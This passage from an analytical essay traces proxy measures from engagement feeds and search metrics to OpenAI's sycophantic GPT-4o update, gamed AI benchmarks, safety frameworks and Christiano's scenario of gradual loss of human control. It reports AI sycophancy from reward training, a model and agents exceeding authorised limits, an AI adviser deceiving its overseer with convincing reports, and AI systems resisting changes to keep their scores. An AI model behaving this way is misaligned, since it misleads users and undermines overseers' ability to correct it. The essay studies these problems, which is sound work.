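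In an exploratory analysis, the researchers simulated a feed that ranked tweets by people's stated preferences instead of engagement. They scored roughly 20 tweets for each person, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

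So a more accurate measure of what people want can still leave them reading abuse of their opponents that they are comfortable with. When two tweets tied on stated preference, the researchers favoured the one without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. To use this rule, the company would have to decide that civility matters even when users don't ask for it.

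The engagement algorithm had already picked about half of the 20 tweets, and real feeds draw on far more, so a full version might work better or worse. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets' content.

### Do feeds make people more extreme?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the stronger claim that algorithms trained to get clicks make users more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. This requires that the algorithm gets more clicks by changing users, not just by finding what already provokes them.

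Changing somebody's tastes can bring more clicks only later, so a program that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for it, though one that learns from a longer sequence of clicks might be. YouTube's 2012 system was designed to optimise for more than the next video, but its stated aim was a longer visit, which is much shorter than the months over which political views usually change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of drifting tastes suggests that a program could, in principle, gain clicks by changing tastes.

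There is only weak direct evidence that these algorithms make people more hostile or extreme. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and others, which tested the effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. It found no significant effect on people's hostility towards the other political side. Studies of YouTube found that people often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected YouTube of leading viewers to extreme videos step by step. The audit of Twitter measured people's feelings straight after each tweet, and those feelings may fade within the hour.

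These results don't rule out a slower effect, separate from Russell's mechanism. If an algorithm leads parties to publish harsher attacks, people in the control group see them too, so comparing them with the experimental group would miss much of the harm. The Polish party's estimate suggests that something like this has happened, but it is one team's guess about its own posts, and nobody has measured how the extra attacks affected Polish voters.

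### A bug that raised revenue

Companies have sometimes changed a measure after noticing that it was misleading. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug in an experiment gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and more people clicked on the advertisements because they looked more relevant beside the bad results.

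Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and Microsoft gave many projects incentives to raise them. A bug that made Bing's search results worse greatly improved both measures. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these goals were good measures for short experiments, the company should worsen its results on purpose.

They resolved the puzzle by splitting the monthly number of searches into three parts:

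searches = users × visits per user × searches per visit

An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so any difference in total searches comes from visits per user or searches per visit. More visits per user are a good sign, because satisfied people come back. More searches per visit are usually a bad sign, although fewer can also mean that people gave up. Suppose 1,000 users each visit ten times a month and search twice per visit, which makes 20,000 searches. A bug that raises searches per visit to 2.2 brings the total to 22,000. If the annoyed users later cut their visits to eight, the total drops to 17,600, but a two-week experiment might end before that happens.

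Kohavi and colleagues therefore advised against judging experiments by searches or revenue alone, and Bing made visits per user a key part of its criterion. It still wanted more revenue, as long as the number of visits didn't fall. A drawback is that, for several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment for longer did not make the estimate of a change any more precise, so an engineer can't always settle a doubtful case by waiting.

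### Learning to ignore advertisements

Google had a slower version of the same problem. If it shows more advertisements, people click on more of them at first, but over the following months they may learn to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how their team at Google measured this "ads blindness".

One group of users sees extra advertisements for about three months while another sees the usual number. Both groups then see identical pages, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what the first group learned during the experiment. Because this method gives no answer until the end, the team added a third group, chosen afresh each day, that sees the extra advertisements for that day only. Its members have ordinary habits, so comparing their clicks with the long-term group's on the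 same pages shows the learning as it happens.

Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. The team used these studies to build a model that predicts the long-run effect of a change from immediately available measures. The model was based on few studies because each took months. The effects of changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict.

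Google acted on the findings. In 2011 it changed the auction that decides which advertisements appear, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements on mobile search by about 50 per cent over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. They worked in the department that sold the advertisements, so this is the company's own account, but companies rarely invent evidence for showing fewer advertisements. In the abstract of *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) suggest that other websites could also show fewer advertisements without losing money in the long run.

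### When companies correct a proxy

Bing and Google both had a commercial reason to make these changes. Annoyed searchers can easily switch to another search engine, and people who ignore advertisements bring in no money. The old measures were bad guides even to profit, so engineers who discovered this could persuade managers without asking them to give anything up. Managers under pressure to meet quarterly earnings might still have refused, but their company would have lost future revenue.

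Facebook's case was harder than Bing's. After the 2018 change, tests showed that the number of daily users had mostly improved, so the change would have looked like a success on a measure like Bing's visits per user. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse. Someone searching for a plumber wants to finish and leave, so a return visit to a search engine suggests that the last one went well. But people may return to a social network because they enjoyed it, because their friends are there or because they want to answer an insult.

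A longer experiment solves the problem only if unhappy users eventually leave. Otherwise a company has to ask users what they want, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely get such answers. Few users fill in surveys, but they all click as they use the platform, so engagement remains the main target for ranking.

The other corrections mostly followed outside pressure. YouTube removed advertising from videos it considered questionable after advertisers began a boycott in March 2017. Facebook's move to play down political content in 2021 followed user surveys and criticism over how protesters had used the site before the attack on the US Capitol that January. Backstrom said the company now felt the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. One of Facebook's data scientists had first proposed limiting the spread of posts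 among strangers more than two years earlier. Advertisers and users can take their money or attention elsewhere, but even Facebook's longest experiments don't include a Polish voter who has never used the site.

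## Do AI developers follow the same pull?

Facebook's ranking program could only choose among posts that people had already written, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on users' approval changes the content itself. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and in April 2025 one update went so visibly wrong that the company published two accounts of what had happened.

### The update that flattered people

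OpenAI finishes training its ChatGPT models with reinforcement learning, and rates each reply by combining several reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

In its April update to GPT-4o, then the default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy* is the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

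This can happen even if nobody reduces the weight on the main signal. Suppose somebody asks whether to put her savings into a café. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, training favours the honest reply. If the developers add approval with a weight of w, the honest reply scores 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w, so training favours flattery once w exceeds 0.5. These figures are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its own.

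Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests, and the results were generally good. It then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what staff called a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. But the release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to set against the favourable results, and OpenAI released the update.

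The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. The company wrote that the update had flattered people and had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

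The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about that year. Its article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is more specific than OpenAI's posts about how the company chose between candidate versions. Several had reached the A/B test, and the one that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day. So the company was considering both return visits and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it chose.

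The two accounts also differ on what testers warned about. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy in HH before the release. If they are right, the testers had a fairly precise objection but no measurement to support it.

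An A/B test would have been a poor way to find the worst harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A trial with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If all seven became absorbed in their conversations and returned every day, they would count as successes.

Going back to an earlier version didn't solve the problem either. OpenAI restored a March version called GG, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic. According to the Times, the company did not want to lose GG's improvements over its predecessors in mathematics, science and coding.

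OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a release. It said it would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. This directly addresses its earlier mistake by letting testers' judgement overrule a favourable number. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company keeps the promise. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

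### Daily users

OpenAI began as a research organisation, and usage did not always matter much there. In early 2023, when Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, started to track how often people used it, some colleagues asked him why that would matter. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure, the Times reports.

In August 2025 OpenAI published a statement of its aims, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

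Microsoft reasoned similarly when it adopted visits per user as a measure for Bing, but someone who confides in ChatGPT may return for reasons closer to a Facebook user's. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports that most people in the studies used ChatGPT as an ordinary tool, while heavy use was correlated with loneliness and emotional dependence. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the correlation does not show that it harmed them, but it does show that frequent use is weak evidence of benefit.

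The company soon faced a conflict between safety and growth. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Many users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that competition had never been so intense. A memo linked to the announcement included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That turned a measure into a target, and making the chatbot more agreeable again might have been the quickest way to reach it.

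In December Altman went further and declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he asked staff to delay other work, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. According to a Wall Street Journal report that appears in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), he wanted them to do this through "better use of user signals". These signals came mainly from ChatGPT, which showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. Employees called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

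LUPO had already helped make GPT-4o popular. According to people who worked on the model, heavy training on user signals hardly improved its results on internal tests of science and reasoning, but it produced what one of them called a "wow" bump in daily users. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

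In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Tangermann took the memo to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. The reported wording does not go that far. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had changed its training to keep feedback from becoming too powerful. A company could also use the same clicks to find replies that confused people. Still, Altman chose to rely more on a signal that had misled the company eight months earlier, because rivals were gaining.

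OpenAI has since given up some approval, though not much. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite loud protests, but Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Altman told employees that month that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 per cent a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, later put the total at 1.2 billion weekly users and said in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI* that the company was "staying very focused" on how fast it was growing.

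Some of the pressure now comes from the law. In June 2026 the attorneys general of 42 American states demanded records from OpenAI about sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people, including parental controls and reminders to take a break (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The allegations have not been proven in court (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026).

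Other developers face the same temptation, but they have not all handled it the same way. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process. A test gives people who object to sycophancy a figure to cite, though it does not prevent the behaviour.

### How shared tests came to run the field

Researchers at these companies mostly compete on *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems with an agreed way to score the answers. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a typical benchmark has a task, a set of examples split between training and testing, a metric such as accuracy, and a public leaderboard. In a famous early example, programs had to recognise handwritten digits.

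In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson trace the practice to a loss of trust. From the 1950s to the late 1980s, AI researchers largely chose their own questions and judged progress by peer review and agreement about theory. Their work disappointed funders, who cut back. The American government then steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks with military or commercial uses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives the leading role to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had enough money and authority to make shared tests the norm.

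This history closely resembles Porter's account of the Army Corps of Engineers. A DARPA official might not follow an argument about grammar or probability, but he could see that a speech recogniser made fewer mistakes than last year's, and he could compare two laboratories without taking either one's word for it. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, had complained in 1969 that glamour and deceit in speech recognition blinded the people who took the money as much as those who gave it. A common test made such deceit much harder.

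Benchmarks also helped correct expert judgement about unfashionable ideas. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how shared datasets, such as the one used in the ImageNet image-recognition competition (2010 to 2017), became central to applied machine learning. Many researchers had dismissed deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to change their minds, and that without such tests the change might have come many years later.

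Koch and Peterson think the same system later narrowed the field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their argument: once researchers need a record score to publish in the top venues, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". Several rival approaches faded quickly after about 2014, partly because benchmarks reward accuracy, which deep learning can reliably improve with more data and computing. Benchmarks give less weight to low energy use or to methods people can understand.

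It is hard to say how much was lost. The abandoned approaches may have faded because they were worse, and nobody knows what they would have achieved with the same money. *Position* (2026) draws on earlier studies to make a narrower criticism that is easier to check. Which of two methods scores higher often depends on the test set, and chance differences between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. A laboratory that announces a gain of half a point may therefore have made no real improvement, even if it reported the score honestly.

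### Competing for first place

By 2025 the most closely watched leaderboard for chatbots was LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors ask a question, see replies from two unnamed models and choose the better one, and the site turns these votes into ratings. GPT-4o reached first place in 2024 with a record rating. In his "code red" memo, Altman wrote that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". The site's test is almost the same as the comparisons OpenAI used in LUPO, so training on user signals also prepares a model for the leaderboard.

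*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

The earlier example of the help desk's ten replies shows how to estimate this advantage. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and luck shifts their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated version will then appear about 20 points better than it is. Fresh votes after the release would remove this advantage, but a company with 27 attempts can also learn what the voters like, and it would keep that advantage.

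The large companies also received much more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI got 20.4 per cent of it and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with openly available parameters together received 29.7 per cent. They also trained a model with and without Arena data to see whether it helped. The model's win rate on a test similar to the Arena rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent when it made up 70 per cent of the training mix.

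Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies. LM Arena disputed the findings and replied that any developer could submit more models, so those that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. This reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than it addresses the statistical point, which holds even if every developer is equally entitled to 27 attempts.

Meta's case also shows that a leaderboard can expose gaming. A version of Llama 4 that the company had tuned for conversation ranked second. When the site tested the version Meta released, it came 32nd, a gap that readers could not have learned about from Meta's announcement alone.

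Tests with fixed answers fail in other ways. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair real faults in published software, and automated tests check each repair. OpenAI helped prepare its 500 problems in 2024, and for a time most developers quoted their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct repairs. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

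These two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one repair, a good programmer may fail it, while a model that has memorised the published repair will pass. Near the top of the leaderboard, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too.

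Even on a sound set of problems, the same model can get two very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

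Somebody comparing Astra with a rival needs the first score, because every model gets the same harness, while somebody who wants to know what the complete product can do may prefer the second. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true only of the higher score. But the foundation had published the lower score on the same day, treated it as the figure for comparisons, and said it was not claiming that Astra had reached general intelligence.

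AI benchmarks have a better record than many targets in public services because rivals have a strong interest in finding faults in a test that somebody else is winning, and they can often rerun it themselves. This protection is weakest when a test is private, slow or expensive to repeat, or when every developer gains from the same flaw.

### Safety problems that leaders can see

A company also has to decide when a model is safe enough to release, and the people who decide are rarely those who study the risks. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, divides safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them. He expects leaders to hold back an AI system while a problem they understand remains unsolved. They may release the system anyway if they can't see the problem or find it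 too obscure.

He argues that solving the visible problems removes the reason to wait, so it can bring the release forward and leave less time for the hidden ones. In his view, such work may do little to prevent an extreme catastrophe, or may even make one more likely. He would prefer researchers to work on the hidden problems or to make them visible.

Suppose the visible problems take four years to solve, the hidden ones take six, and the company releases its system as soon as it sees no unsolved problems.

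| What researchers do | Years until release | Years of hidden work left at release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4 | 2 |
| Solve the visible problems two years sooner | 2 | 4 |
| Solve the hidden problems two years sooner | 4 | 0 |
| Make the hidden problems visible | 6 | 0 |

The result depends entirely on the assumption about when the company releases. If competition forces it to release after three years whatever happens, work on the visible problems no longer affects the date and only removes a year's worth of faults from the system. Wei Dai's argument is strongest for a cautious company, and for problems so serious that people can't correct them after release.

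The researcher John Wentworth replied that he worried less about false confidence. He thought the methods people use to solve visible problems often make hidden ones worse, and his main example was training on human feedback. The GPT-4o update fits this objection quite well. Researchers had developed training on human feedback partly because people can recognise good behaviour that they can't write down as a formula, and OpenAI used it to make a model that was too good at pleasing people.

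Christiano, who helped to develop the technique, had already defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that companies would soon have adopted something like it anyway, so the research had sped up AI progress only a little. He also thought that researchers could hardly make progress on harder problems without first trying the simple solutions. Sycophancy is some evidence for his view, because researchers could measure in trained chatbots what had been a theoretical concern.

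The history of that concern supports Wei Dai's distinction, if not his whole conclusion. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's own guidelines told its models not to flatter people. But the people who approved HH had no test results on sycophancy. OpenAI hurried to build the missing tests after the public failure, but a company can learn this way only if it can quickly reverse the first failure.

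### What the safety frameworks count

Several developers have written rules that tie their precautions to *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds are targets in the sense used here, because release decisions depend on them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* openly states a preference for measurable risks. Under the April 2025 version, the company tracks a category of danger only if it can measure the risk and other conditions are met, including that the harm would be severe and hard to undo. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Georgetown Law points out that the same revision removed mass manipulation. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other rules, so when it released HH ten days later, its policies still covered the risk but no longer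 set a threshold for it that could stop a release.

There is a reasonable case for this condition, because a threshold that nobody can test gives staff nothing definite to enforce, and executives can always declare that a model is below it. Cybersecurity allows a clear test, since a break-in either succeeds or fails and developers can count the successes. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's highest level, "Critical", for cyberattacks. On 1 September it announced that the model had reached that level and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI still released the model to the public, but the threshold led it to withhold the full capabilities.

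The risk from biological weapons is harder to measure, because nobody can run the real test. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since helping a capable group is different from helping it create something new. But the decision depends on Anthropic's judgement of where one ends and the other begins, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the model.

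Anthropic has also changed what depends on its thresholds. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on written risk reports, which can discuss dangers that no test captures. In that respect, Anthropic has moved away from easily measured goals, but it has also given itself more room to continue development despite a worrying result.

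The scores for everyday safety show the preference more plainly. In October 2025 OpenAI reported a 65 per cent drop in the rate of replies that did not fully follow its guide for mental health conversations. A grader can check one reply against a guide in seconds, but the harm that families described in their lawsuits built up over weeks of conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. The Stanford psychiatrists who praised GPT-5's individual answers also found that it could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. A company that judged safety only by the rate of bad replies could see a large improvement and still miss much of the problem.

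### A release that failed its safety tests

Safety test results can also lead a company to hold back a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* points out that slowing down could hurt the company commercially when competing models are only weeks apart. It also quotes Altman telling TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". That statement alone would be weak evidence, but OpenAI also gave up a planned release despite the commercial risk, which counts against the view that developers always let growth decide.

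It also fits Wei Dai's account of how leaders behave. Testers can often tell from a log whether an agent went beyond its permissions, and OpenAI's executives didn't need persuading that the problem mattered, because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o after good test results, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after bad ones. Neither decision tested its 2025 promise to block a model that worries the people who have talked to it even when the numbers are fine.

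## Could the combination cost people control over society's direction?

OpenAI could undo its flattering update to GPT-4o within about a day. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines a future in which people can no longer make corrections like this, even though no machine has attacked anybody. He calls it "going out with a whimper". He doesn't number his premises, but there are five:

1. Companies, police forces and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable proxies.
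2. Those that hold back lose ground to those that don't.
3. As the systems get better at raising the proxies, the proxies stop tracking the goals behind them.
4. People notice and repair the proxies. This works for a time, but the job eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that also pursue measured results.
5. People lose the ability to change course.

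Christiano expects this only if researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In a comment on the post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

He gives four examples of how pursuing the proxies could stop serving the goals. Companies make profits by giving consumers things they value, but eventually profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer, eventually by hiding their failures and coercing people who might complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, while the public gradually loses the ability to see what the problems are. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world,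 but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

Using a second AI system to check the first may not solve the investor's problem. Suppose she gives an AI adviser $10 million to spend on reducing malaria, and keeps using it as long as she is satisfied with the results. The adviser can satisfy her for less money by producing a convincing report than by preventing malaria. If she gets suspicious, she can send somebody to count patients. But if she funds thousands of projects, she will need a second AI system to check them, and she may judge that system by how confident its audits make her feel. Her check would then depend on her own satisfaction, just as her judgment of the adviser did.

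Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In his scenario, people do get richer for a while. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and "appear to be prosperous" is itself one of the goals the systems pursue.

### Dantzig's diet

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to solve a large class of planning problems by computer. He also used it to plan his own diet on an IBM 701, and told his wife to serve whatever was in the plan. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up on the computer's plans and ate sensibly.

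An early critic of Christiano's scenario thought that people typically try a new method on everything, soon notice where it gives silly answers, and keep it for the problems it suits. For example, computers can't calculate with love or justice, but people didn't stop caring about either when computers arrived.

One reply was that Dantzig could read the menu before anybody ate it, whereas a system that acts on its own may do harm before anyone checks its output. A trained system's mistakes are also usually less obvious than the 500 gallons of vinegar on Dantzig's menu. The reply works well for a program that ranks posts or runs an advertising auction, but it is weaker where a person still has to approve each decision.

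Another defender said the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, so history has no real precedent for it. That may be true, but it also weakens the case for the scenario, because earlier technologies then can't be used as evidence for it either.

### What has happened since 2019

The critic's second objection was that companies already used machine learning widely, yet nobody could see the scenario beginning. Defenders answered that AI still had very little economic impact, and that biased classifiers and social media feeds were early signs. In 2026 the objection no longer applies to the whole scenario, because evidence now supports several of the scenario's premises.

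| Premise | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institutions hand decisions to systems that pursue proxies | Strong: hospitals used predicted cost to select patients, and social networks rank posts by engagement |
| Competition punishes those that hold back | Mixed: OpenAI relied more on user signals when rivals gained, but later shelved a model that failed safety tests |
| Proxies come apart from goals | Strong, in field studies and in experiments with trained models |
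| Repairs work for a time | Strong: the hospital tool's makers found a better label, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update |
| Repairs come to follow measured results | A few cases, such as Facebook judging a fix to its engagement score by the effect on that score |
| People lose the ability to change course | None |

The successful repairs don't settle the argument, because Christiano expected people to fix such problems for a while and his critics expect them to keep doing so. A better test would be whether repairs become slower or more expensive as the systems get more capable, but the cases so far are too few and too different to show a trend. Facebook's reluctance also involved a chief executive who could have overruled the score.

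One commenter doubted that human reasoning would fall behind, since people could use AI to improve it. The investor, for example, could ask an independent AI system to explain the weak points in her adviser's reports. This would help if she could tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one. Bob faces the same difficulty in Christiano's example of his vote.

### Why single out measurement?

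Machine learning had other limitations in 2019, such as needing very large datasets and being poor at working out causes. The critic pointed out that a country has at most a few hundred figures for its annual output, so machine learning might improve the study of individual markets much more than the study of whole economies. Anyone could build a worrying scenario on that difference too.

A defender replied that deep learning would probably overcome most of these limitations, and that the hardest would be getting systems to do what people mean instead of what they measure. The first prediction has held up fairly well, because language models learned a great deal from unlabelled text. The second seems to have held up less well, because these models have become much better at following vague instructions, and AI graders can now score some goals that used to need a human judge.

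Christiano conceded to another commenter that advanced AI need not be better at easily measured goals than at other goals. He expected it to be because existing machine learning relies so heavily on trial and error. If developers learned to train systems just as well on slow and vague goals, there would be much less reason to expect the rest of the scenario.

### What could make it permanent?

People who lose influence over society may still be able to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates people's effective influence from 0 to 1, and reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where they have also lost every realistic means of regaining it. A city that lets an AI system run its hospitals may have little say in daily decisions, but it can take back control if the council can still cancel the contract and hire people who know how to run a hospital.

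Clarke suggested five reasons why people might not take control back:

- **Collective action.** A company or country that gives up AI on its own falls behind, even if everyone would be better off giving it up together.
- **Regulatory capture.** People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
- **Ambiguity.** The figures look good, and critics have only a vague sense that life could be better.
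- **Dependency.** Society can't run without the systems, and once the medical and law schools have closed, few people can take over the work.
- **Opposition.** The systems resist changes that would lower their scores. An AI police service that minimises complaints might offer better protection to people who don't complain.

His closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But settlers used the land to bring in more settlers, and in 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. The danger was hard to see at first, because early contact was mostly peaceful and trade made the Māori richer. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi. The British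 later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war, and by 1872 they had a large say in the country's future.

This shows that a group can lose control through a series of trades that each look sensible. It is little evidence of how likely that is with AI, and Clarke called his precedents far from decisive. He also did not look for cases where the same pressures did not lead to lock-in, leaving that for later work. Pollution may be one such case. Profit is a poor proxy for social benefit because it leaves out the harm from dirty air, but governments have corrected for this with taxes and laws, and the world is much cleaner than it would otherwise be.

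### Does lock-in require power-seeking AI?

A later objection is that AI may become indispensable, but this would not be a catastrophe, because people can safely depend on a system if they can still find and fix its faults. Social media, for example, would be very hard to ban, but people only need to be able to change it, and YouTube did change its recommender.

The same objection applies to every item on Clarke's list except opposition. Collective action and ambiguity are already problems, and there is no obvious reason they would stay unsolved for centuries unless something prevented a solution. Regulatory capture is a problem of bad people controlling AI, and it can arise even if the AI does exactly what they want. Dependency would lock in the use of AI, but not its faults. Only opposition would lock in the faults, and it requires AI systems that try to keep or gain power.

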